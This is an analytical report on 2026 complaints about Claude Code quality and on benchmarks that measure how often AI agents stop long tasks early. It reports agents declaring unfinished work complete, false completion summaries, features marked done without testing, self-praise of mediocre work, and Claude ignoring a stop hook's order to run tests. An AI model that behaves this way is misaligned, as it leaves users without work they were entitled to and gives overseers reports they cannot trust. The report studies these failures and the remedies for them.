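Claude writes out reasoning, called thinking, before it acts or answers. In benvanik's logs, the median length of a thinking block fell 67%, from about 2,200 characters in the period up to 8 February to about 720 in late February. Claude Code began omitting this text from the logs on 5 March and was omitting all of it by 12 March.

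Claude estimated the length of the missing text from the signature, a string of characters attached to each block. In 7,146 blocks that had both text and signature, the two lengths had a correlation of 0.971, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The method is reasonable if that relationship stayed the same after the text disappeared. It gave an estimate of about 600 characters for the weeks after 12 March. The February fall doesn't depend on this method, because the logs still contained every block of text then.

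A shorter block is harder to interpret. The logged text may have been only a summary of the model's reasoning. The median also gives every block equal weight, so many short blocks before routine steps would lower it even if the model still reasoned at length about hard steps.

### The stop hook

The figure most relevant to unfinished work comes from a stop hook, a script that runs when the agent tries to end its turn. This one searched Claude's last message for phrases such as "good stopping point" and "should I continue", and made the agent continue if it found one. It fired 173 times in the 17 days from 8 March and had never fired before that date.

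The count may be zero only because nobody was tracking the phrases yet. The analysis gives no date for the script. According to the analysis, benvanik added each phrase after a specific incident and had not needed the hook during the good period, so the hook probably did not exist for much of the time before 8 March. He could have searched the older logs for the finished list of phrases, but the analysis does not mention that he did.

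Only 18 of the 173 firings counted as premature stopping. The largest group, 73, came from phrases that denied responsibility for a fault, such as "not caused by my changes", and another 40 involved requests for permission. The categories add up to 149 and the daily counts to 176, so neither matches the reported total of 173. Some firings may have been false alarms, since the script looked for phrases such as "pre-existing" and "getting long" anywhere in the message. An agent that correctly reported an old bug would have set it off.

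### Cherny's reply

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on GitHub and repeated his reply on Hacker News under the name bcherny. He wrote that hiding the thinking text changed only what users saw, not how much the model thought. He believed that Claude, when it analysed the logs, had probably mistaken the absence of that text for a lack of thinking.

Cherny offered a separate explanation for the February figures, which that objection doesn't cover. On 9 February, with the launch of Opus 4.6, Anthropic introduced adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how long to think instead of working to a fixed budget. In early March it also lowered the default reasoning effort, the setting for how much the model thinks and writes, from high to medium. Cherny called medium "a sweet spot on the intelligence-latency/cost curve for most users". He said that a message in the product had told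 users about the change, and that they could reverse it with a command.

In a later reply to another user, bcherny said he had read five of the user's transcripts, all at high effort, so medium effort could not explain the errors in them. Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it made things up, including a version number and a list of software packages, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. bcherny suspected that adaptive thinking had given some turns too little reasoning, and suggested temporarily switching it off. One user said this made a huge difference, but another still got poor answers.

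### Anthropic's postmortem

Later that month Anthropic published its own investigation, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which blamed three product changes and said that the API was not affected.

| Change | In force | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March–7 April | Shorter waits and lower token use | Users found Claude Code less intelligent |
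| Old reasoning cleared from idle sessions | 26 March–10 April | Faster and cheaper resumption | A bug discarded reasoning on every turn |
| Word limits in the system prompt | 16–20 April | Less wordy output | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

Anthropic lowered the effort setting because Opus 4.6's thinking sometimes took so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In its tests, medium effort gave "slightly lower intelligence with significantly less latency" on most tasks. Medium effort also made users' allowances last longer. When people complained, Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most users stayed on medium. Anthropic eventually reversed the change, which it called "the wrong tradeoff".

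The bug involved how Anthropic stores conversations. To avoid processing the whole conversation again on every turn, Anthropic keeps a processed copy, called a cache, for a limited time. When a user comes back after more than an hour, the copy is gone and the model must process everything again. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports an extreme case, described by Cherny, in which one message in a 900,000-token conversation could use up a large part of a user's allowance.

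Anthropic meant to drop the old reasoning from such sessions once, when the user returned, but a bug made Claude Code drop it on every later turn as well. If the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, the agent lost even its reasoning from the current turn. It kept working but gradually lost the record of why it had made its choices, so it repeated itself and picked odd tools. The change was meant to save tokens but ended up using more, because the repeated deletions kept invalidating the cache. This probably explains why some users ran out of allowance sooner.

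The bug was a frequent problem for some people. Simon Willison had 11 such idle sessions open when he read the postmortem. He estimated in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Willison, 2026) that he spent more time in old sessions than in new ones.

Of the three, the word limits were the closest to an instruction to be brief. Anthropic told Claude to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in a final response, "unless the task requires more detail". Opus 4.7, which it was about to release, tended to be wordy. Several weeks of testing showed no harm. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran more tests, one of which showed the 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

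Neither limit applied to code, so the model wasn't being told to leave programs unfinished, but coding quality still fell. The size of the effect is hard to judge because Anthropic didn't name the test or give its margin of error. InfoQ also cites, as confirmation, a Reddit user who improved the output by countering the brevity instructions. One user's uncontrolled trial can't confirm much, particularly since his workaround addressed several other faults at the same time.

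### The dates don't fully match

InfoQ concluded that the symptoms in Laurenzo's complaint "align closely" with Anthropic's three causes. The kinds of symptom do, but the timing is off:

| Week beginning | Files read per edit | What Anthropic changed |
|---|---|---|
| 26 January (from 30 January) | 21.8 | |
| 2 February | 6.3 | |
| 9 February | 5.2 | Adaptive thinking becomes the default |
| 16 February | 2.8 | |
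| 23 February | 3.2 | |
| 2 March | 2.5 | Medium effort becomes the default |
| 9 March | 2.2 | |
| 16 March | 1.7 | |
| 23 March | 2.0 | The bug begins |
| 30 March | 1.6 | |

About two-thirds of the fall from 6.3 to 1.6 came before March, and none of the changes described in the postmortem had taken effect by then. The word limits were introduced two weeks after the logs end, so they can't have contributed. The change to medium effort and the bug may explain some of the further decline in March, but the larger number of sessions may also explain some of it.

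That leaves the new model, adaptive thinking and benvanik's own work as possible causes of the February decline. The timing of adaptive thinking fits well, and Cherny's transcripts show it going wrong for at least one user, but Anthropic didn't list it as a cause. Willison took the postmortem to mean that "the models themselves were not to blame", which seems right for the three faults the postmortem covers. His reading goes too far for the February decline, because under adaptive thinking the model decides how much to think.

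Reads per edit also measures preparation, and an agent can finish the job after reading too little or stop halfway after reading everything. The case is good evidence that product settings can make an agent careless, but it offers little evidence that they make an agent stop early, beyond the 18 times the hook fired.

### Degrading a model or choosing a default

Anthropic wrote that "we never intentionally degrade our models", but it had chosen a default setting that its own tests showed to be slightly less capable. Both can be true, since only the setting changed, but a user who didn't know about the setting would have noticed no difference between this change and a degraded model.

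Anthropic knew that medium effort would lower quality slightly, but it announced the change, so this was not deliberate degradation, which would mean hiding a known loss of quality. On 4 March, it told Max and Team subscribers about the new default and how to change it in a release note, reproduced in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68*. The trade-off was probably sensible for people with simple tasks, but it served others badly. One programmer who replied to bcherny had not known about the change until the quality "nosedived", and lost perhaps a day of work. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, also reported that Pro subscribers could not change the effort level in Anthropic's desktop app or in Cowork, its agent for office work.

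The word limits are harder to classify. Anthropic expected no loss of quality, so it did not knowingly make the product worse. But it does not mention telling users about the limits, and they could not easily have traced a problem to a line in the system prompt.

Speed and cost are even harder to separate as motives, because using fewer tokens both shortens the user's wait and lowers the provider's bill. A commenter quoted by InfoQ suspected that Anthropic wanted to spend less on idle sessions and that latency was "a convenient excuse". Nothing in the postmortem rules this out, and Cherny had openly named cost as one of the considerations.

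Anthropic had reason to economise on computing power. Its annualised revenue had risen from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion in April, and Nolan reported outages and stricter usage limits at peak hours. A spokesperson denied that the company degraded its models to cope with demand. The most prominent claim that it was short of computing power came from an executive at OpenAI, a competitor.

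The logs are weak evidence about whether Anthropic rationed thinking when its servers were busy. After 8 March, the estimated median length of thinking was 589 characters during Californian working hours and 485 in the evening and at night. Rationing during the working day would have produced the opposite pattern. Claude attributed the low figures to evening internet traffic, but a single user's tasks also vary with the time of day.

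benvanik's analysis also argues that shallow thinking saves the provider nothing, because mistakes lead to more requests. This is the same point as with the placeholders, and it is a fair one. The figures behind it are poor, though. They show an 80-fold rise in requests, from 1,498 in February to 119,341 in March. But benvanik sent 5,608 prompts in February, and each prompt needs at least one request, so the February count must be missing most of them.

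Agents make flat subscriptions especially hard to sustain, since one instruction can start hours of work. Anthropic's head of growth said that usage had "changed fundamentally" since the company designed its plans, according to Fortune (2026). The magazine also cited a report that Anthropic had begun charging business customers by usage. Such pricing reverses the provider's incentive to limit output, because the provider earns more when the agent writes more.

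### Effort settings after April

*Mantle for Bedrock, smarter defaults, and cleaner hooks* (2026), from the newsletter Claude Code Cheat Sheet, and *Claude Code Changelog*, a copy of the release notes, both report that the default returned to high effort on 7 April for API, cloud, Team and Enterprise users. Neither lists individual Pro and Max subscribers. Anthropic wrote later in April that all users "now" had the higher default, so some of these subscribers may have waited longer for it than the dates in the postmortem imply.

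Later models had higher default levels. Anthropic introduced a level called xhigh, between high and max, as the default for Opus 4.7 (Anthropic, 2026). Its release notes for late May list high as the default for Opus 4.8 (Anthropic, 2026).

Higher effort led to complaints about cost instead. MCP Directory's *Claude Code Effort Levels Explained (2026)* (2026) describes a developer, Vincent Schmalbach, who logged 8.9 million and 8.5 million tokens in two heavy weeks but only 1.4 million in a week at the end of June, at the same subscription price. The site attributes the drop mainly to the new defaults. They can't fully explain it, because higher effort makes each task use more tokens but doesn't by itself reduce the number of tokens a subscription buys. Anthropic may have counted the new model's tokens more heavily against the allowance, or Schmalbach may have used Claude Code less.

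### Other investigations by vendors

Anthropic had a similar problem the year before, when users complained in August and September 2025. The company's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced the complaints to three faults in its servers and said that Anthropic never reduces quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load". The most widespread fault sent some requests to servers set up for much longer conversations. In the worst hour, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people were affected much more than others.

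Another of the faults came from an approximate method that Anthropic used to find the most likely next tokens quickly. On some hardware, the method occasionally missed the most likely token, which unintentionally lowered quality. Anthropic replaced it with an exact method and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

OpenAI investigated complaints about its coding agent, Codex, that autumn. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported that the team had found no single large cause. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and OpenAI stopped using it. A bug that could make the model switch languages mid-sentence affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Tests of two months of prompt changes found no harm.

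The Codex team found that results got worse each time the agent compacted a conversation, which means replacing it with a summary when the context window is nearly full. A growing share of sessions included at least one compaction, although the number of turns and tokens per session had stayed fairly steady. People were also connecting more outside tools to the agent, and the team advised them to keep their setups simple. Part of the decline may therefore have come from changes in how people used the product, which are hard to tell apart from changes in the product itself.

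Neither company found deliberate cost-cutting, but both were investigating themselves, and outsiders can't check most of what they reported. Their admissions of fault are more convincing than their denials of a cost motive.

Similar complaints continued in 2026. In *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user wrote that GPT-5.5 at its xhigh setting no longer worked for hours, and that ChatGPT Pro now answered faster and "often with less material attached". A lower thinking budget would produce both symptoms, but so would a more efficient model or easier tasks. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published an investigation of these reports.

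Anthropic was still adjusting the same settings that autumn. The Claude Code change log (Anthropic, 2026) shows that from 30 October two more versions began to summarise idle conversations of over 200,000 tokens and to use the summary if the cache had expired. On 3 November Anthropic changed how effort levels are set for subagents, the helpers that an agent starts for parts of a job. A subagent that runs on a different model now uses that model's own saved or default level, so a programmer who has chosen xhigh for a session may get less effort on some of the work.

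## How often agents stop before a long task is done

Logs like benvanik's come from one person, whose projects change from week to week. A benchmark gives every model the same tasks and budget and records how each run ends, so it can show how often agents stop with work left to do. Of four recent benchmarks that report this, one found that agents themselves ended 91% of the failed runs, and another found only 19%. Much of the gap comes from differences in the budgets the researchers set and in what they counted. Two of the four involve no programming, so they are evidence about agents in general rather than coding assistants.

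### Stopping within 100 turns

*NL2Repo-Bench*, from December 2025, has agents build 104 Python libraries from specifications that average about 18,800 tokens. It sets no limit on turns and scores each library with the original project's tests, which the agents cannot see.

| Model | Early termination (under 100 turns) | Non-finish (never called "finish") | Average turns | Average share of tests passed |
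|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Thinking (Alibaba) | 49.0% | 46.2% | 70 | 13.8% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 13.4% | 84.5% | 78 | 21.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 0% | 1.9% | 181 | 37.0% |

Qwen3-Thinking and GPT-5 hardly ever worked past 100 turns and then declared the job done. This happened in about 5% of Qwen3-Thinking's runs and 2% of GPT-5's. (GPT-5's percentages don't match any whole number of runs out of 104. They fit 13 and 82 runs out of 97, so a few runs may be missing.)

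Agents that worked longer did not always produce a better library. Kimi K2, a Chinese model, averaged 275 turns and passed 22.7% of the tests, only slightly more than GPT-5 passed with 78 turns.

The cutoff is 100 turns regardless of a library's size, although the originals could have from 300 to 120,000 lines of code. An agent that gives up on a huge library at turn 101 doesn't count as stopping early. The models took a little over two turns per tool call on average, so 100 turns is only about 45 calls.

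Another of the benchmark's experiments gives the cutoff some support. When the researchers capped the number of turns Claude Sonnet 4.5 could take, its scores rose steadily as the cap increased from 50 to 200, even on the smallest libraries. That model, at least, needed more than 100 turns for a typical library. But a model that writes more code per call may need fewer, and the early termination rate would then overstate how often it left work unfinished.

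### Stopping with most of the budget left

*SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the work an agent had done and how much of its budget remained. The researchers built 1,050 tasks in seven simulated businesses, such as a travel company, a factory and a team that publishes planning documents. To measure the size of a task, they had a rule-based program complete it and counted the tokens that passed between the program and its tools. The tasks fall into five bands, named after the largest workload in each: 64K, 128K, 256K, 512K and 1M. A document task has 6–10 pages in the smallest band and 52–105 in the largest.

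Each task's budget was the number of tool calls the program had made, plus half the number of those calls that did business work. A program written for the task could therefore always finish within the budget. To stop by choice, an agent had to submit a final answer, then confirm that it was sure when the harness prompted it.

The researchers looked for failed runs in which the agent submitted a final answer with less than a quarter of the goals met and more than half of the tool allowance unused. They examined two of the five models more closely, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol:

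| | Gemini, 64K | Gemini, 1M | Sol, 64K | Sol, 1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 78.6% | 8.1% | 51.4% | 1.9% |
| Goals met in failed runs (median) | 66.7% | 1.2% | 66.7% | 17.1% |
| Allowance left in failed runs (median) | 18.1% | 96.1% | 8.7% | 53.9% |
| Failed runs with under a quarter of goals met and over half the allowance left | 0% | 83.0% | 0% | 48.1% |

The last three rows cover only failed runs that the agent ended itself and for which the researchers had both measurements. The last row represents about 74% of all 210 runs at the 1M size for Gemini and 42% for Sol.

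In the travel setting, Gemini sometimes did less in total on large tasks than on small ones, not just a smaller share. The smallest tasks had 16 bookings, and it completed nearly all of them. The largest had between 224 and 320, and it completed about one booking on average. The larger tasks also had longer routes, which made each booking harder, but this can hardly explain the whole difference. In *LIFEBENCH*, o3-mini also wrote less in total when asked for the longest texts.

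The other three models stopped this way less often, in about 41% of their failed final answers at the 1M size. The exact thresholds don't matter much. Across all five models, the rate at that size was 54.0% with the allowance threshold at 50%, 58.9% with it at 40%, and 47.5% with it at 60%.

xAI's Grok 4.6 completed 52.4% of the large tasks in the 1M band. In one of these runs, it made all 256 bookings in 3,571 tool attempts, 170 of which produced errors.

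### Eleven pages out of 81

In one of Sol's runs that stopped this way, the agent had to publish 81 planning documents, many of which depended on others. For each document, it had to fetch the current versions of any others the document relied on, calculate some terms with a script from the harness, get the document reviewed, publish it and update a tracker.

Sol submitted a final answer after completing 11 pages and using 172 of its 1,715 permitted tool attempts. After an automated prompt to confirm that it was sure, it submitted again without making another tool call.

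Sol had used about 16 attempts per page up to then. With 1,543 left for 70 pages, it could have used 22 on each, about 40% more. The remaining pages may have needed more attempts, since later pages can depend on more of the earlier ones and the task could include changes to pages already published. But the steps were much the same for every page, and Sol had already carried them out 11 times. The harness had not yet replaced any of the conversation with a summary, so Sol had not lost its instructions through summarization.

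The instructions may have made stopping easier, though, by explicitly allowing it, which a user who simply asks for 81 pages doesn't do. They told agents that a final answer would end the task "whether complete or incomplete", and asked for an explanation if work remained. An agent that stopped at page 11 and said the work was unfinished was following the rules.

### The same model in another harness

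Liu and colleagues also ran Sol on 50 of their finance tasks in OpenAI's Codex, with the same reasoning effort and the same tool allowances:

| | Main harness | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 9 | 42 |
| Agent submitted a final answer and failed | 38 | 8 |
| Allowance ran out | 3 | 0 |

The success rate rose from 18% to 84%, so the low scores in the main test can't be due to the model alone. But the experiment changed several things at once, and we can't tell which of them made the difference. Codex called the business tools directly, while the main harness required the agent to write its requests as JSON in a prescribed layout. Codex also summarised long conversations in its own way, and the requests went through a different provider route.

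The finance tasks are also a poor test of early stopping. In the main harness, Sol met 85.8% of the goals in the largest finance tasks but completed none of them, because the final accounts also had to pass review and be published. Few of those runs can have ended with most of the goals unmet. Codex evidently helped Sol finish tasks that were already mostly done, but the experiment doesn't show that Codex would have kept Sol working on the other 70 pages.

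### Stopping without knowing what remained

In *SkillHorizon* the agent could reread the task and see which pages it had not published. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested agents on work where they first had to find out what needed doing. Its simulations are based on 47 real cases of patient advocacy, which means helping a patient get care that a clinician has recommended. In one of the original cases, a patient with two kinds of public insurance needs a walker. The advocate has to find out which insurer pays, get a prescription and order the walker from a supplier.

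Fourteen models tried each case three times, for a total of 1,974 runs. An agent could take up to 150 actions, such as making a call or filling in a form, and could see how many it had left. Agents achieved all the required outcomes in 921 runs. The other 1,053 ended as follows:

| How the incomplete run ended | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent called "finish" with required work open | 744 | 71% |
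| The agent reached the limit of 150 actions | 219 | 21% |
| Other | 90 | 9% |

Agents stopped before carrying out any operation, such as placing an order, in only 3% of the early finishes. Most agents therefore did part of the job, unlike Gemini 3.8 Flash on the largest *SkillHorizon* tasks.

Models differed a lot in how they failed. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash averaged 46 actions per case, and none of its 87 incomplete runs reached the 150-action limit. Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines Lab, used all 150 actions in 54% of its runs. Raising the limit might help Inkling but would do little for Gemini.

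These agents never saw the list of required outcomes, so an agent could stop because it wrongly believed the case was closed or because it didn't know what to try next. To see how much this mattered, Vasudevan and colleagues gave two models steps they knew would work. The share of runs that achieved every required outcome without breaking a rule rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and from 44.0% to 97.2% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.2.

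Both models could nearly always do the work once it was identified, so most of the times they stopped early, it was probably because they failed to find the next step. "Lazy" describes that fault poorly. It also differs from Sol's fault at page 11, where the next step was the same as the one before.

### How often the final report is wrong

Vasudevan and colleagues also checked whether the agents' final summaries claimed the case was complete. Two reviewers judged each summary without knowing which model had written it or how the run had scored, and other reviewers settled their disagreements.

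Agents clearly claimed completion in 717 summaries, but 233 of these (32%) came from runs that had not achieved all the required outcomes. Claude Opus 5 was right in 88% of its claims, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 30%. These figures exclude another 34% of the summaries, in which agents reported a mixture of finished and unfinished work.

The rate is approximate because the reviewers often disagreed. The first two had a Cohen's kappa of 0.48, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

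Those 233 false claims came from about 22% of the incomplete runs, while agents clearly claimed to have finished in about 53% of the runs that did achieve everything. A clear claim is therefore some evidence that the work is done, but much too weak to replace a check.

Rates of false completion claims vary even more in other tests, too much to give a general rate. Vasudevan and colleagues cite *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026), which found that false reports of success made up 45–48% of failures in the parts of τ²-bench, a test with simulated users, where only the agent could change the shared system. They made up 3% in the part where the user could change it too. In AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, they made up about 76% of failures among runs that included a self-assessment.

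### Running out of time

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that agents rarely stopped too soon and usually ran out of time. Its 46 tasks are done at the command line and include reproducing published experiments, repairing data pipelines and playing long games. Agents had 90 minutes for each task. A program then scored the result from 0 to 1, with credit for partial work, and a score of 0.95 or above counted as resolving the task. Of 782 runs across 17 models, 50 resolved the task.

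Of 660 unresolved runs, 518 (79%) ended because time ran out while the agent was still working. The agent stopped on its own in 124 (19%), and harness errors ended the other 18.

There should be 732 unresolved runs, not 660. The 660 figure is exactly right without Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, two of the best performers, so the researchers probably made this breakdown before adding them. Even if agents had ended all 72 missing runs themselves, timeouts would still account for 71% of the failures.

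The agents that ran out of time were not close to finishing, with average scores from 0.10 to 0.35 depending on the model. Some agents that stopped by themselves had done more. Kimi K2.7 Code averaged 0.51 in the runs it ended early, while its predecessor, Kimi K2.6, averaged 0.11.

Li and colleagues call an early exit a "false finish" if it scored at least 0.75, and they found 14. Half of these came from seven different models that each stopped on the same legal task with about 20 minutes left, so a single easily missed requirement could explain all seven. The label is based on the score, not on what the agent reported, so a false finish doesn't necessarily mean the agent falsely claimed to be done.

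### Why the rates differ

The simplest rate to compare is the share of failed runs that the agent ended itself:

| Benchmark | Budget | Failed runs the agent ended |
|---|---|---|
| *SkillHorizon* | Tool attempts, scaled to the task | 91% |
| *BABA-Bench* | 150 actions | 71% |
| *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* | 90 minutes | 19% |

Much of the difference probably comes from the limits set on each run. Runs in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* lasted 88.9 minutes on average out of a maximum of 90, so most agents had little chance to stop early. An agent that would have given up after two hours counts as a timeout under a 90-minute limit. The researchers had also adjusted the tasks until they were hard for one model to complete in 90 minutes, which made timeouts likely. In *SkillHorizon* the limit grew with the task, and only 169 of the 2,826 failed runs reached it.

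The definition of early stopping matters just as much, because it can reverse the ranking of models on the same runs. By the measure in *NL2Repo-Bench*, Claude Sonnet 4 is the most persistent model, with no early terminations. It called "finish" in 102 of its 104 runs but passed every test for only five libraries. By the measure in the table above, it ended at least 98% of its failed runs itself, compared with about 15% for GPT-5, which usually waited for an answer that never came.

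Neither ranking is quite fair. A library can fail a test because of a bug in finished code, so many of Sonnet 4's failures may not involve missing work. GPT-5 had in effect stopped too, even though it never called "finish". *SkillHorizon* avoids the first problem with its stricter rule, because an agent that has met under a quarter of the goals has clearly left work undone. By that rule, early stops make up about 28% of the failed final answers across tasks of all sizes, and most of these stops come from the largest tasks.

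Results also vary with settings and harnesses. GPT-5.6 Sol was the weakest of five models in *SkillHorizon*, where it ran at medium effort. In *BABA-Bench*, it ran at its maximum setting and achieved all the required outcomes in 60.3% of runs. The tasks are too different to show what the setting contributed, but either result alone would give the wrong idea of the model.

Changing the harness doesn't always matter as much as it did for Sol. In *NL2Repo-Bench*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored between 39.2% and 40.2% in three harnesses. In one of them it already averaged 182 turns, so a harness that kept it working longer might have added little.

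### What a comparable measure would record

To compare stopping rates across benchmarks, researchers would need to record the same things for every run, including successful ones. They would note whether the run ended because the agent declared the task finished, waited for a reply, reached a limit or hit an error. They would also measure how much of the required work was complete and how much of the time, token and tool-call budgets remained. They would check the agent's final report separately.

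Runs that time out need special treatment because they don't show when the agent would have stopped. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. They calculate the death rate at each stage among the patients still under observation, rather than counting the survivors as cured or leaving them out. AI researchers could likewise report what share of the agents still working after 30 minutes, or after a quarter of the pages, stopped at that point. A benchmark with a short limit and one with a long limit could then give similar figures for the period both cover.

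It would also help to know whether an agent could have continued. When an agent stops, the harness could save the state of the work, tell the agent to carry on, and measure how much more it completes within the original budget. *SkillHorizon*'s confirmation question is a weak version of this test because an agent can answer it without looking at the work again, as Sol did.

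## Why agents stop early, and what keeps them working

GPT-5.6 Sol stopped at page 11 of 81 with most of its allowance left, so a bigger allowance would not have helped. Companies that build coding agents have described two mistakes that can cause such stops. A model may act as though it is running out of room when it isn't, or it may treat a partly finished job as done. Developers have found remedies for both but have published few measurements of how well these work.

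### A wrong estimate of the remaining room

Cognition makes Devin, a coding agent that runs on models such as Anthropic's Claude. In September 2025 it rebuilt Devin for a new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025), this was the first model the team had seen that was aware of its own context window. When the model estimated that it was near the limit, it began to summarise its progress and hurry to finish the task. It sometimes took shortcuts or left work incomplete even though it had plenty of room left in the window.

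Cognition named this "context anxiety", though the team had observed only a wrong estimate and a change in behaviour, not an emotion. Sonnet 4.5 consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, although its figures were very precise. It also tended to run several commands and read several files at once, which filled the context window faster and brought on the behaviour sooner.

A reminder at the start of the prompt did not stop the model from wrapping up early, so Cognition added another at the end. OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide* similarly recommends putting instructions at both ends of the text in long prompts generally, which worked better in OpenAI's tests than putting them at only one end.

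Cognition also switched on Anthropic's test version of Sonnet 4.5 with a million-token context window, but never let Devin use more than 200,000 tokens. A conversation of 150,000 tokens fills three-quarters of a 200,000-token window but only 15% of a million-token one, so the model no longer appeared to be near its limit. According to Cognition, it then behaved normally.

This is the best evidence that the wrong estimate caused the early stops, because the amount of context Devin could use stayed the same. But it is one company's account, and Cognition did not report how many tasks the model left incomplete with and without the trick. Switching on the larger window may also have changed something else, such as which servers handled the requests.

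### Compaction and context resets

A long job can outgrow any context window. The harness, which is the software around the model, can deal with this in two ways:

| | Compaction | Context reset |
|---|---|---|
| What the harness does | Summarises the earlier conversation and lets the same agent continue | Starts a new agent with an empty window and a handoff file |
| Advantage | The agent keeps its place in the work | The new agent has no long history behind it |
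| Weakness | The agent may still wrap up early | The new agent knows only what the file contains |

In Anthropic's tests, Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up early so persistently that compaction alone was not enough for it to do well on long tasks. Anthropic's explanation is that compaction shortens the history without giving the agent a clean slate. Resets solved the problem but made the harness more complicated and used extra time and tokens.

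A reset also depends on a good handoff. According to the Chinese programming site CSDN, each new agent in Anthropic's harness could consult a feature list, a progress file, the project's Git history and a start-up script. The model's own notes may not be enough. When Cognition let Sonnet 4.5 rely on its own notes, Devin did worse than with Cognition's summaries. The model sometimes paraphrased the task and left out important details, and it occasionally used more tokens on the notes than on the problem.

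When Anthropic moved to Claude Opus 4.5, it dropped the resets and ran its agents in one continuous session with automatic compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says that the behaviour was gone and the resets had become "dead weight". The company's other account says only that Opus 4.5 "largely removed" the behaviour. Neither gives a rate for either model or explains what Anthropic had changed in training. Still, dropping the resets would have been a serious mistake if the behaviour had persisted, so Anthropic presumably saw a clear difference.

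Later models may be able to work for much longer. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026) quotes Silas Alberti, Cognition's head of research, who asked Claude Fable 5 at bedtime to keep working until he woke up. He said it worked for eight hours and made real progress, whereas earlier models had stayed on task for a few minutes or perhaps an hour. This is a customer testimonial on the seller's website, and Alberti doesn't say how much of the job the model finished.

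### Declaring the job done too soon

An agent that knows how much room it has left can also stop early because it misjudges how much work remains. Anthropic had this problem in November 2025 while using a series of agents to build whole applications. ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* describes how, after earlier agents had built some of the features, a new one would declare the entire project finished. Context resets may make this more likely, since a new agent sees working code but does not remember the plan.

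Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long running agents* describes the remedy. Before any coding began, an initial agent wrote a detailed list of everything the application had to do. Later agents worked through it one feature at a time. For an invoicing program, the list might begin like this (an invented example):

```json
[
  {"feature": "Create an invoice", "works": true},
  {"feature": "Export an invoice as a PDF", "works": false},
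  {"feature": "Send a reminder after 30 days", "works": false}
]
```

An agent that reads this file can see that two features are missing. But the list can be wrong, because agents often marked features as complete without testing them from start to finish, according to ericfode's summary, *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*.

Anthropic published no comparison of agents with and without a feature list. The closest evidence is from *BABA-Bench*, where two models' success rates more than doubled when researchers told the agents which steps would work. But those agents were handling patients' cases, and a list of working steps reveals more of the solution than a list of goals does.

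### A separate evaluator

An Anthropic engineer reported in March 2026 that agents tended to praise their own work confidently even when it was obviously mediocre. He therefore had a second agent, the evaluator, judge the work. It was lenient too, but he found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make an agent critical of its own work.

Before each stage of a project, the two agents agreed on what would count as done. The building agent proposed what it would make and how to check it, and the evaluator reviewed the proposal until both accepted it. For one stage, a level editor for a video game, they settled on 27 criteria. The evaluator then opened the finished program in a web browser, clicked through it as a user would, and reported faults. If the work fell below a minimum score on any of several measures, the builder had to try again.

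The evaluator needed several rounds of adjustment. In early runs it found real faults, then dismissed them as minor and approved the work. The engineer read its logs, looked for judgments he disagreed with and rewrote its instructions. Even after these changes, it missed some bugs.

To test the design, he asked first a single agent and then the full harness to build a program for making retro video games. The single agent's program looked fine, but the characters in the game did not respond to the controls. The harness produced a game he could play, but it cost more than 20 times as much.

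That comparison can't show how much the evaluator helped, because the harness also had a planning agent, which expanded his one-sentence request into 16 features. He also describes only one program from each system. For the same money, he could have run the single agent 20 times and kept the best result.

More direct evidence comes from a second project, in which the engineer used Claude Opus 4.6 to build a music production program in about four hours for $124. The evaluator found that the record button switched on and off without capturing any sound, and that users could not move clips along the timeline. These defects resemble the placeholders of 2023, except that the missing recording code was hidden behind a button that responded to clicks instead of being marked by a comment. Without the evaluator, a user might not have noticed until they tried to record something.

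By then the engineer had stopped checking every stage, because Opus 4.6 needed less supervision than its predecessor. He concluded that an evaluator is worth its cost only on work the model can't yet do reliably by itself.

### Stop hooks and repeated runs

A developer can have a script, rather than another model, check whether the work is done. benvanik's stop hook did this by searching the agent's last message for suspicious phrases. A hook can also check facts, such as whether the agent has run the tests since it last changed the code.

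In April 2026 the programmer LatencyKills complained on Hacker News that Claude Opus 4.7 kept ignoring a hook of this second type. The hook had worked perfectly with earlier models, according to the post, *Claude 4.7 is ignoring stop hooks*. It was supposed to send Claude back to work with orders in capital letters to run the tests, but Claude repeatedly ended its turn without running them. When LatencyKills asked why, Claude apologised and said it had been "prioritizing 'wrapping up'", but it ignored the hook again a few turns later.

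Claude's explanation is weak evidence, because a model can give a plausible reason for its behaviour without reliable knowledge of the cause. Some commenters blamed the script instead. One thought it returned the wrong exit code, the number Claude Code uses to determine how to treat the result. Another pointed out that the script's message was not valid JSON. This is true of the version in the post, where a quoted string runs over several lines, so Claude Code may not have read the message as an instruction to continue.

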